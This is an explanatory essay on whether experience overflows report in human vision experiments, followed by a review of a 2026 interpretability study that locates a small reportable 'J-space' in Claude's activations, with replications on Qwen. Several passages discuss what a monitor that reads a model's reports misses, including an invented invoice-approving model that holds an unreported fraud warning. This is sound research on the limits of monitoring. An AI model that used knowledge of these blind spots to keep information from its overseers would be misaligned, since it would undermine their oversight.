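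Phillips describes a general reply to experiments that claim to find experience without access. One can accept the experimenters' account of what information people held but deny that it was conscious before they accessed it. He applies this to a study in which volunteers rated their confidence after each judgement about a change. They had about ten items available in fragile memory and just under six in working memory, and their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both. The researchers took this as evidence that fragile memory is conscious. However, volunteers gave ratings only for items that a cue had already marked, so the ratings don't show that they had the same insight into the other items, just as success with a cued rectangle doesn't show that someone could detect a change in all the rectangles.

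The same kind of answer works against experiments on the other side. Sergent and colleagues used a cue to draw people's attention to where a faint target had been, up to 400 milliseconds after it had gone. The cue reduced the number of trials on which people said they had seen nothing. They concluded that the cue had made people conscious of targets they would otherwise have missed, which is the kind of effect Phillips had proposed for Sperling's tone. But Phillips does not accept the result as proof. People may have experienced the target every time but been able to report it only when it entered a more durable memory, which the cue may have helped it to do. If an item either enters that memory or is lost completely, people who lose it will say they saw nothing.

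Measuring experience without asking for reports may not solve the problem either. When each eye sees a different picture, people's experience alternates between the two, and researchers can follow the alternation from eye movements and pupil size. In one such study, frontal areas, which many associate with access, were less active when people did not have to report the changes. The study compared these alternations with a replay in which the pictures on the screen themselves changed. Phillips points out that this comparison can identify what causes the alternation, but that any frontal activity experience always requires would occur in both conditions and cancel out.

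The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed looking for many signs of consciousness and testing whether they form one cluster or two. Two clusters would be some evidence that experience and access are different. Phillips replies that defenders of access already recognise preconscious information, which a person would become conscious of by attending to it, so they could say that one cluster belongs to preconscious information and the other to experience and access together.

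Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing?*, presented what they describe as empirical evidence for phenomenal consciousness without access. Such evidence must ultimately come from what participants say or do, so a critic can try Phillips's answer here too, and the experimenters need to show that unconscious processing could not have produced the same responses. Another approach treats phenomenal content and access as two conditions a state must meet to be conscious at all, instead of two kinds of consciousness. The fragile memories would then be unconscious until the person accessed them. This would change how the memories are classified, but not the results of an experiment that found them.

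### What cueing can reveal about a monitored system

Both sides of the dispute agree that the brain processes more than people report. Phillips says Sperling's result shows that "more is stored than can be retrieved", a phrase he credits to the psychologist Max Coltheart.

A monitor that relies on reports therefore misses the same information whether or not Block is right about overflow. Suppose a listener learns about the eight rectangles only from what a volunteer can say about them once the second display is showing. The volunteer can give four orientations, so the listener misses the other four, whether or not the volunteer experienced them. Likewise, we can measure how much of a language model's computation a program misses when it reads the model's reports, without deciding whether the model experiences anything.

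Accessible information is not always accessed, so a reportable state may never appear in a report. The retro-cue experiment showed that volunteers had seven rectangles available, but they answered about only one on each trial. Similarly, questions about randomly chosen items can show that a monitor misses a great deal, but they don't give the monitor the missing information during ordinary use.

Phillips's doubts about cues also apply, in a different form, to questions put to a language model. Attention in such a model takes information only from earlier positions, so a question at the end of a text can't change the activations already computed for that text. A tester can save those activations and ask many different questions from exactly the same starting point, whereas nobody can check directly that a person's state before the cue was the same whichever cue followed.

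The answer may still depend on work that the model did after the question. In the invented case of the model that approves invoices, an auditor might ask after a payment whether the invoice looked fake. The model might say yes because the question made it examine the invoice properly for the first time. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the warning was available when the model approved the payment. To check this, the auditor would have to look for the warning in activations from before the question.

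Tests with fixed options can also overstate what a monitor would learn from the model's own words. A model that chooses correctly between "fake" and "genuine" more often than chance has some relevant information, but it might never have mentioned fraud in an open answer. Similarly, asking volunteers to choose between "changed" and "unchanged" may overstate what they consciously remember.

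## Experiments on whether unreported letters and colours are seen in detail

Block's argument for overflow fails if people experience only fragments or the gist of the letters they can't report. They might see letter-like shapes in most places and assume these are letters. "There were letters everywhere" may then be a complete report of their experience. Experimenters have tested this by changing the parts of a display that people don't have to report.

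### False letters outside the cued row

De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009), in *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations*, flashed faint letters, covered them with a mask and only then cued a row. On some trials they rotated or flipped one letter. People could not reliably recognise this false letter when it lay outside the cued row, and they still felt they had seen only real letters. The researchers concluded that people reconstruct letters from partial information, helped by their expectation of seeing letters.

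Kouider, de Gardelle and colleagues (2010), in *How rich is consciousness?*, built a general account, called partial awareness, on this idea. The brain represents a letter at several levels, from fragments of its shape up to its identity, and a person can have access to one level without the others. In Sperling's task, people would have access to the identities of the letters in the cued row but only to fragments elsewhere. *Sid Kouider on Partial Awareness*, a post by the philosopher Richard Brown, describes supporting evidence from the Stroop effect, in which a printed colour word interferes with a judgement about colour. The made-up word "geren" interfered like a real colour word, but only when people expected colour words and could hardly make out the letters.

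Block objected that faint letters and a mask before the cue would have weakened iconic memory, so it was unsurprising that people made errors on 10% to 15% of trials when detecting rotated letters. His objection is reasonable, since even a bright blank field after the card roughly halved accuracy in Sperling's experiments. People might also have experienced the false letter but forgotten it before they could report it.

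Block and Kouider disagree less than they seem to about the uncued rows. According to Brown, Block told Kouider they agreed that people have a degraded experience of these rows, which does not let them identify the letters. Kouider thinks people have this experience because they have partial access to the letters, whereas Block thinks they have it without access. Experiments with false letters can show how coarse the unreported content is, but they can't settle this disagreement.

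### Judging colours without losing letters

In *We See More Than We Can Report*, Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014) looked for a simple summary that might outlast an experience that fades before anyone can report it. They marked one row to remember with a white rectangle, then showed people 24 coloured letters in four rows of six for 300 milliseconds. Almost a second after the letters disappeared, a square marked one place in that row, and people named the letter that had been there. They then judged whether the colours in the other three rows, or in some blocks the marked row, had been of high or low diversity. High-diversity colours came from anywhere on a wheel of 19, while low-diversity colours came from six neighbours on the wheel, a different six on each trial.

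In the first experiment, 12 people judged the uncued rows correctly 66% of the time and the cued row 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, nine people remembered an estimated 3.08 letters of the cued row when they also had to judge the other rows' colours, and 2.94 when they only had to remember letters, so the extra judgement did not seem to impair letter memory. When the researchers told the same people to attend to the colours first, colour accuracy rose from 65% to 75% but letter memory fell to 2.47. People could therefore shift attention to the colours, but this impaired their letter memory, which judging colours under the normal instructions had not done. People who did better on one task also did not do worse on the other.

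A test of nine people can't establish that judging the colours has no effect at all on how many letters people can name, but Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, got the same result on an ordinary monitor. The result did not hold farther out in peripheral vision, when they projected the letters in a large circle about 21 degrees from where people were looking. There, 21 people named 50.5% of the cued letters when the colour question concerned the cued part of the circle and 47.0% when it concerned the rest. Their colour judgements were also less accurate for the uncued part, at 66.3% against 74.4%.

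### How much a diversity judgement requires

A summary statistic is a property of a whole group, such as the average or the spread of its colours. Judging an average accurately is weak evidence that someone saw the individual items accurately, because errors about them tend to cancel out. Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher (2019), in *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus*, simulated an observer who saw the colours of 18 letters with an imprecision of about 60 degrees on the colour wheel. The observer placed a single colour in the correct half of the wheel only about 70% of the time, but was right about the average of all 18 more than 95% of the time.

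Diversity measures how spread out the colours are, and errors in representing single colours add to that spread instead of cancelling. If every colour is represented imprecisely, a narrow range can look like a wide one. To match people's accuracy in judging diversity, the simulated observer had to represent single colours to within about 40 degrees. So people's brains probably represented some of the uncued colours fairly precisely.

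The simulation doesn't show that they did so for every letter. Suppose someone sees the exact colours of two uncued letters and nothing of the other 16. They answer "low" if the two colours would fit within a run of six neighbours on the wheel, and "high" otherwise. On low-diversity trials they are always right. On high-diversity trials, the two colours have an 8/19 chance of being more than five steps apart, so they are right 42% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 71%, better than the 66% that people achieved.

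In a harder version of the experiment, the six low-diversity colours came from random places on the wheel, so knowing how close two colours were no longer helped. People were right 62% of the time. Someone who saw the exact colours of three letters and answered "low" whenever at least two of them matched would be right about 65% of the time.

Gross and Flombaum argued similarly in 2017, estimating that three colours would be enough for the easier version. Bronfman and colleagues reply that this assumes perfectly precise colour vision and knowledge of the two ranges, although nobody told people whether their colour judgements were right. With realistic errors, more letters would be needed. They add that even three uncued colours would be more than people could report, which is enough for the mild form of overflow they defend. But three colours are far less than a detailed experience of the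 whole display.

The same limit applies to any measurement of what a monitor misses. A correct answer about a whole set shows that the system had some information about the set, not that it represented each item in detail. If the model that approves invoices correctly labels a batch as more suspicious than usual, it may have detected only two or three of the bad invoices.

### Seeing variety without seeing colours

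Phillips makes his usual reply to the 2014 study, that the brain may register many individual colours and use them to judge whether colour diversity is high or low, without the person experiencing each colour. He suggests that people experience the uncued rows generically, as letter-like forms in various colours, while the specific colours remain unconscious.

The researchers had two pieces of evidence that people's impressions of the uncued colours were conscious. People could press an escape button if they had no impression of these colours, and nobody pressed it on an ordinary trial. When the uncued letters were white, six of the nine people in one experiment used the button appropriately, on an average of 93% of these trials. Phillips points out that people with a generic experience of colour would do the same. The other three people also weaken the evidence, since they evidently did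 not use the button as intended even when there was no colour to see.

In the other test, 12 people saw the letters for 17 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and rated how well they had seen the colours before judging the diversity.

| How well people said they saw the colours | Diversity judgements correct |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 47% |
| Partially | 68% |
| Well | 84% |

Another 13 people judged whether most letters were red or blue, and did better than chance even when they reported seeing no colour. Bronfman and colleagues concluded that people can judge a dominant colour unconsciously but need some awareness of colour to judge diversity. Phillips explains the results more simply: a mask may destroy the precise colour information needed to judge diversity but leave enough to tell red from blue, whether or not either kind of information is conscious. The two groups may also have differed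 in how much they had to see before reporting that they had seen something.

Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016), in *Can you perceive ensembles without perceiving individuals?*, asked more directly about awareness of individual colours. The *Yale Daily News* describes three experiments with 12, 24 and 36 people. In the first, people also chose between four descriptions of their experience, ranging from no colour to clear colours on individual letters. In the others, the researchers shuffled the colours among the uncued letters partway through some trials, which kept the diversity the same. People judged the diversity accurately but described their awareness of individual colours as coarse or absent, and they never noticed the shuffling.

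Hawkins and colleagues used the same four descriptions. For the uncued letters at the edge of vision, the average answer was 1.99, where 2 meant a vague sense that the letters had colours but no clear view of individual ones. The average for the cued letters was only slightly higher, at 2.18.

Failing to notice the shuffling is weaker evidence than these descriptions, because people may have seen the original colours but forgotten them when the shuffled ones appeared, just as the Amsterdam volunteers forgot many rectangles. The 2019 paper makes this point and adds that people might experience a variety of colours without tracking which letter had which colour. It predicts that they would notice new colours, such as red and green in place of blue and yellow.

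Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher also proposed in 2016 that people experience summary statistics outside the focus of attention. On this view, someone looking at the Amsterdam rectangles might experience what share were vertical, but not which ones. Summaries are small enough to report, so people could have a genuine impression of the whole display without any overflow. According to *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements*, a defining feature of such summaries is that people can form them without conscious access to the individual items. Whether people can form them without attention is less clear, and *Ensemble perception requires attention* describes the evidence as far from consistent.

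Defenders of overflow find it hard to imagine what seeing only a summary would be like. Block doubts that anyone could experience a grid of letters without experiencing any particular shapes. Bronfman and colleagues point out that if you blur a picture of a rectangle until you can't tell which way it is turned, you can't tell that it is a rectangle either. They ask how colours could look varied to someone who sees no colours. Phillips replies, using an argument from Block's earlier work, that an image need not be definite in every respect. He also cites reading experiments in which people did not notice when words away from where they were looking were replaced with strings of Xs.

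Critics of overflow cannot easily use partial awareness to explain the colour results. Fragments of a cyan B are themselves cyan, as Phillips notes, so someone who saw the fragments would have seen the colour. That leaves the critics with the generic view, and the data fit both that view and overflow.

### People who deny seeing an unexpected object

All these participants knew that a display was coming and roughly what it would contain. In studies of inattentional blindness, people concentrate on one task while something unexpected appears, such as a person in a gorilla suit, and many then say they noticed nothing. Researchers have usually concluded that these people did not see the object.

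Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this assumption in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. They needed so many because each person can take part in only one critical trial, after which they may expect something unusual. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near one edge of the display, for the same fifth of a second as the cross. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on, and 63.6% of the 107 answered correctly. A group in which 27% knew the side and the rest guessed would get about the same score.

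In a larger version of the experiment, the effect also appeared among the 204 people who said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. As a group, they did better than chance, with a score equivalent to about 60% correct.

The effect was much smaller in the fifth experiment, where an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. People who denied noticing the shape did only slightly better than chance on its features, equivalent to scoring about 52% on colour and 55% on shape. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

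In the fourth experiment, people could have guessed the unexpected shape's colour correctly without seeing it. They tracked either black or white squares, and the shape was also black or white. They missed it 29% of the time when it matched the squares they were tracking and 87% of the time when it did not. Someone who had noticed nothing could therefore reason that the shape was probably the colour they were not tracking. The researchers think such reasoning inflated the colour result, which is why they used orange and green in the fifth experiment.

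### How a bias towards "no" hides information

A person who answers a yes-or-no question has to decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes". People in these studies may demand a lot of evidence because they doubt that what they glimpsed counts as unusual, fear that they will have to describe it, or worry that a "yes" will make them look as if they neglected their task.

Signal detection theory separates this caution from a person's ability to tell when something is there. The calculation needs some people who saw no object at all. Call the share of "yes" answers *H* when there was an object and *F* when there was none. The function *z* turns each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes zero. Sensitivity, written *d′*, and bias, written *c*, are then

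*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means a preference for answering "no". In the fifth experiment, 71% of people who were shown an object said they had noticed something, compared with about 7% of those shown nothing. These rates give *z* values of roughly 0.55 and −1.45, so *d′* is 2.0 and *c* is 0.45.

The theory implies that if the same people had not favoured either answer, about 84% of those shown an object would have said "yes". Denials would have fallen from 29% to 16%, so nearly half of them reflect caution rather than a lack of evidence. False reports would have increased, with about 16% of people shown no object also saying "yes". These figures assume that the evidence varies equally with and without an object, but Nartker and colleagues found that moderate departures from this assumption made little difference to their measures of sensitivity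 and bias.

Follow-up questions also produce biased answers. When the researchers asked whether the line had been red or blue, 78% of people who had seen no line guessed blue. A test that showed only blue lines would therefore have found high accuracy among people who had seen nothing. Calculating *d′* for colour avoids this problem by comparing answers to blue lines with answers to red ones.

The results are for groups, so they do not show which of the people who said "no" had some information, and some may have had none. They also do not prove that anyone experienced the object. Nartker and colleagues, who include Phillips, tentatively favour degraded awareness, because a deliberate judgement about an object is normally evidence of conscious perception. This reasoning is in some tension with Phillips's earlier suggestion that unconscious information might guide the choice between "changed"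 and "unchanged" in Amsterdam. The researchers allow for an unconscious explanation, and their main finding, that people who said "no" still had some information as a group, holds under either explanation.

A person, or a language model that has learned to be cautious, may therefore deny noticing something and still have information about it. To find out how much, a tester has to ask the same question when there was nothing to notice, and then ask those who said "no" to choose between specific alternatives.

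## The reportable part of Claude's internal activity

Experimenters have to infer what a person left unreported from that person's later answers. With a language model, they can read the activations directly and alter them to see which answers change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did both in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the small reportable part had most of the influence on what the model names and on its answers to two-step questions. Both findings depend on how they separated the reportable part from the rest.

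### From an activation to a list of words

The numbers in an intermediate activation have no labels. The model converts only the last layer's activation directly into token scores, using a fixed matrix called the unembedding. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) estimates what an earlier activation would contribute, on average, to the last layer's activation, then applies the unembedding to that estimate.

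Adding a vector to *h*(ℓ, *t*), the activation at layer ℓ and token position *t*, changes the activations in the layers above, and attention carries the change to later positions. The last layer's activation therefore shifts at position *t* and at each later position *t′*. If the added vector is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian matrix ∂*h*(final, *t′*)/∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) is a table of these proportions. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation.

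A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it is making of that word. In a question about legs, pushing an activation towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely, while in a story about an attic it might make "web" more likely. Across many texts these particular effects should largely cancel, leaving the tendency to say "spider" itself. The researchers therefore averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts:

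*J*(ℓ) = average over *t*, *t′* ≥ *t* and texts of ∂*h*(final, *t′*)/∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

The average includes later positions, so it captures words the model might eventually say as well as the next word. The texts were 128 tokens long, and ten were enough to beat older methods. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

The matrix *J*(ℓ) then stands in for all the remaining layers, and the model's usual output step follows:

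lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

Here *W* is the unembedding, "norm" rescales the vector as the model normally would, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by score gives the list of words. Each row of the product *W J*(ℓ) is one token's J-lens vector. A token scores highly when the activation has a large component in the direction of its vector.

A hypothetical model has activations of only two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "spider" and "ant". On average, its later layers double the first number and cancel the second. The unembedding then gives "spider" a score equal to the doubled number and "ant" the negative of that score. If we ignore the rescaling, an activation of (1, 5) gives "spider" a score of 2 and "ant" a score of −2. The second number is five times as large as the first but has no effect on either score.

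The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation without the Jacobian. It works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens, another older method, uses a map trained for each layer to predict the model's eventual output, so it tends to show the answer too early and leave out the steps towards it. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the J-lens on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the step most reliably on every set. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which fits its purpose of showing something other than the output.

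### Separating the J-space from the rest

There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so mixing enough of them can reproduce almost any activation exactly. If every mixture counted as reportable, everything would be. The researchers therefore allowed only a few vectors at a time, with no negative amounts:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *a* ≥ 0 and *k* usually at most 25

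The J-space is the set of all points that such short mixtures can produce. Each choice of vectors produces its own wedge of points, so the J-space is a collection of wedges rather than a single flat region. For a given activation, a search procedure looks for the closest such mixture. The mixture it finds is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

This definition makes the boundary partly a matter of choice, because it depends on *k*, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary and vary between experiments. The leftover could also contain reportable content, such as a concept that the model can describe in a phrase but that has no token of its own.

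### How much the J-space holds

The researchers numbered each layer by its depth as a percentage, from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third, the lens produces mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it lists recognisable concepts, many of which stay near the top of the list over several tokens. In the last few layers, it lists the next token. For example, the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively deeper layers, and finally the rest of the word.

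The lens might fail in the early layers even if they hold reportable content, so the researchers looked for the boundary without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation shifted gradually with the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped from one country to the other when the blend crossed a threshold. This suggests that something in the model does change at that depth. It doesn't show that the J-space causes the change, because the non-J-space component's response also became nearly all-or-nothing, slightly deeper in the model.

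In the middle layers, the median activation contained about 25 J-lens vectors. The researchers counted them by adding vectors to a mixture until another one improved its match to the activation no more than a random direction would. The reportable share of variance, which was at most 10%, includes only what these vectors explained beyond what the same number of random directions did.

The 15% peak for sparse-autoencoder features would change if each feature were weighted by how strongly and how often it fires. Features aligned with the J-space fire more strongly than average, but in the second half of the middle layers they fire less often than average.

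Related words appear together in the top 25 vectors, so the vectors don't represent 25 separate ideas. After reading the single word "shark", the model already had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" in its top 25. To count separate items, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words were among the top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present, and any one layer held just one or two. When the words belonged to one category, almost the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read, probably because the model was representing the category through its members. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the top 25 within a few words.

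These counts could be too high or too low, according to the invited responses in Dehaene and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache think 25, far above the three or four items of human working memory, is too high because several words can describe aspects of one object or scene. They suggest treating the contents as a single "state of mind". Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, warn that the model may hold concepts the lens cannot list, which would make the count too low. The six unrelated words are better evidence of a limit than the 25 vectors, but only for things with single-word names.

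Tasks can also compete for space. When the researchers asked Claude to keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in mind while copying a sentence, words for the two appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. With citrus fruits and an arithmetic problem, when one appeared at a token, the other appeared there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer to the arithmetic problem still reached the top of the list somewhere in the sentence on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only that task.

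These limits apply to one token position at a time. Attention can retrieve what the model computed at any earlier position, so a word that has left the current list may still be available. Sperling's observers had no such record once the image had faded. A monitor that reads every position has access to much more than six words, but it must also identify which words still matter.

### Effects on naming and two-step answers

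To test whether the J-space affects what the model says, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout just before Claude gave it as its answer. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with an equal amount of the vector for "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby.

This result partly follows from the method, which selects J-lens vectors for their effect on words. A fairer test starts with a representation found another way. The researchers recorded Claude's activation after prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They split this vector into a mixture of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swap with each part separately.

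Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. With J-lens vectors alone, the rate was 88%. These rates include trials where the new item reached the top five without coming first, so they don't measure how often Claude changed its answer.

The researchers then swapped the remainder again, this time clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values so that later layers could not rebuild the concept inside the J-space, and the remainder's effect fell to zero.

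For the two-step questions described earlier, the representation of the unspoken step came from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and posed different questions about it. One two-step question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Exchanging the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changes the answer from eight to six, although neither word is in the question or the answer. The table shows the two-step results alongside those for naming.

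| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation's variance in its J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| What counted as success | New item among the top five | New answer in first place |
| Swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Swapping the remainder with a clamp | 0% | 6% |

The clamp on two-step questions held only the words that made up the concept's own J-space part, plus the word naming the concept if it was not already one of them, and left the rest of the J-space free to change. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through those words. The other 6% might have passed outside the J-space or through other words within it.

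The two-step result could have a simpler explanation. Neel Nanda suggests in his response that the model's vector for "Paris" might be roughly its vector for "France" plus a direction meaning "capital city". Swapping France for another country would then change the answer directly, even if the model never worked out the country first. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if Claude works out the country first and then uses it.

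The J-space had less influence with other kinds of content. The researchers applied the same swap to different questions about a concept, for example replacing "France" with "China" whether the question was about the country's capital, language or continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the right answer for the new concept was the model's top answer 76 times. The swap worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Doubling its strength raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had only been weakly present in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's vectors for number words.

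The same word can have different effects at different layers. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. When the researchers removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the first part of the middle layers, Claude could still name the concept if asked. But when told to name something else in the same category, it failed about five times as often as before. Removing the vector near the end of the middle layers made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction. The earlier representation helped Claude avoid the word, so a word in the readout is not necessarily one the model will say.

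### Why a small share of variance can have a large effect

The effect of a change in an activation depends on both its size and how strongly later layers respond to it. In the invented model with two numbers, suppose that the first number is always 1 or −1 and the second is always 5 or −5, independently. The first number accounts for only 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%, of the variance, but it determines every choice between "spider" and "ant" because the later layers use only that number to make the choice.

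Something similar seems to happen in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP responded to different directions in an activation. In the middle layers, its response to J-lens vectors rose to roughly ten times its response to random directions. A small group of attention heads also copied J-lens vectors especially strongly and accurately. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, Claude reported a concept they had inserted 9% of the time, down from 54%. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled randomly chosen heads.

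In the swap experiments on naming, the researchers scaled every change to the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so if the J-space part of a concept has 6.5% of the variance, the remainder is almost four times as long in the model. The 59% and 5% therefore compare equal amounts of each part, and the remainder's effect at its natural size could be larger than 5%. In the experiment with inserted thoughts, however, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, so its size alone is unlikely to make its effect as large as the J-space part's.

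If the J-space part of an activation were a quarter the length of the remainder, and later layers multiplied it by ten while leaving the remainder unchanged, it would produce more than twice as large a change as the remainder. This is only an illustration, since the real response varies with the layer and with whatever else the activation contains.

On other tasks, circuits can respond to the remainder while ignoring the J-space, for example when Claude decides where to break a line.

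### What a list of single words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts take several tokens to write. "Photosynthesis" shows up at best as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black", which a person or program reading the list could easily misunderstand. In a test with intermediate steps one to four tokens long, the readouts and swaps became much less reliable as the number of tokens increased.

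Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that ended just before the word would naturally appear, and averaged the activations at that point. They then corrected for what all words share and used each average as a vector for the whole word. This lens worked about equally well for short and long concepts. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

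A version that takes more compute, the "oracle lens", trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into vectors. On a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance in activations during the model's replies. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers rescaled the activations so that minor directions counted for more. But the 10% covers only what short mixtures of single-token vectors can reproduce, and the model may be able to put more than that into words.

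The list doesn't show how its words relate, so "attack", "user" and "protect" could describe opposite plans. The model might store these relations in its activations without the lens showing them. The researchers also found readouts in the middle layers that they could not interpret, but did not measure how often this happened.

The first third of the layers is still poorly understood. The jump at about layer 38 is some evidence that concepts take time to form, but the lens might be missing concepts in earlier layers. It approximates all the computation between an activation and the last layer as one average linear step, which is least likely to be accurate when many layers lie in between. Researchers also can't yet explain how information enters the J-space, so even where the lens works, they can't predict whether a particular piece of information will appear.

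### The J-space and a true workspace

Butlin and colleagues ask readers to suppose that the model has a shared store of the kind global workspace theory describes, which they call the W-space. The J-space would then be an attempt to locate the W-space using the tokens in the model's vocabulary. That vocabulary has separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", as well as punctuation with no meaning of its own. The W-space might instead contain one representation of a dog, another of a sheepdog, and separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

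The J-space could therefore include material that is not in the W-space and omit material that is. Using the J-space to estimate the W-space's size or effects could give results that are too high or too low. If removing the J-space leaves an ability intact, the model might still be using parts of the W-space that the lens missed. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of this mismatch. In the early part of the middle layers, MLPs responded even more strongly to the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space than to the J-lens vectors. Those features may be closer to the model's shared representations.

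Butlin and colleagues question whether there is a unified stream, which would need common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see some signs of these mechanisms, but find the evidence from attention heads that copy J-lens vectors inconclusive, because the results are averages and the heads might handle only parts of the J-space. A workspace in the traditional sense would also need specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules.

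Dehaene and Naccache are more confident and call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research, although they note that a model lacks the loops of activity that sustain information in the brain. They also say that all-or-nothing entry, which they regard as a signature of conscious access, "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose further tests based on research with people, including one of whether the J-space helps to link two items across a gap. In a preliminary version, Claude saw sequences whose first word determined the last. Removing the J-space impaired its predictions when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

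The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. According to AXRLab's newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he argues that the study drops most of the requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. He also objects that the older logit lens finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers chose the boundary between the workspace layers and the output layers after seeing the results. The researchers acknowledge both points in the study.

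Hoel's first objection is somewhat persuasive against the name "global workspace", but less so against the two-step results, because a representation that affects future words isn't necessarily one the model uses as an intermediate step toward a different answer. A monitor can use those results whatever the J-space is called.

### Replications on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. They used 25 texts instead of 1,000. Nanda concluded that they had replicated the study's core claims, but the individual results were mixed.

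| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into distinct bands | Similar, but less clear |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Noticing a typing error | Replicated |
| Finding a loosely associated word | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
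| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Failed |

The most relevant result here comes from the two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate step at first seemed to work, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris were so close in its activations that swapping one could have the same effect as swapping the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Qwen was using the country as a separate step. He suggests that the rhyme and arithmetic experiments may have failed because the experimenters made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Those explanations are plausible but untested, so the evidence that the J-space carries intermediate steps is much stronger for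 Claude than for Qwen.

The group also found that certain Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean", appeared in Qwen's readout after ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and an unexpected line break that turned a sentence into verse. Each of these phrases is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. When the researchers pushed activations away from the phrases, Qwen more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. Simply removing the phrases had little effect, and Nanda describes the finding as preliminary. It suggests that what a J-lens shows depends partly on which phrases in a language are single tokens. An English-centred model might have a similar state that doesn't appear on the list.

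Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but not for reliably flagging everything important, and he expects many false positives. He thinks it takes little enough compute for other laboratories to try. His group built a version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors, though they did not check it thoroughly.

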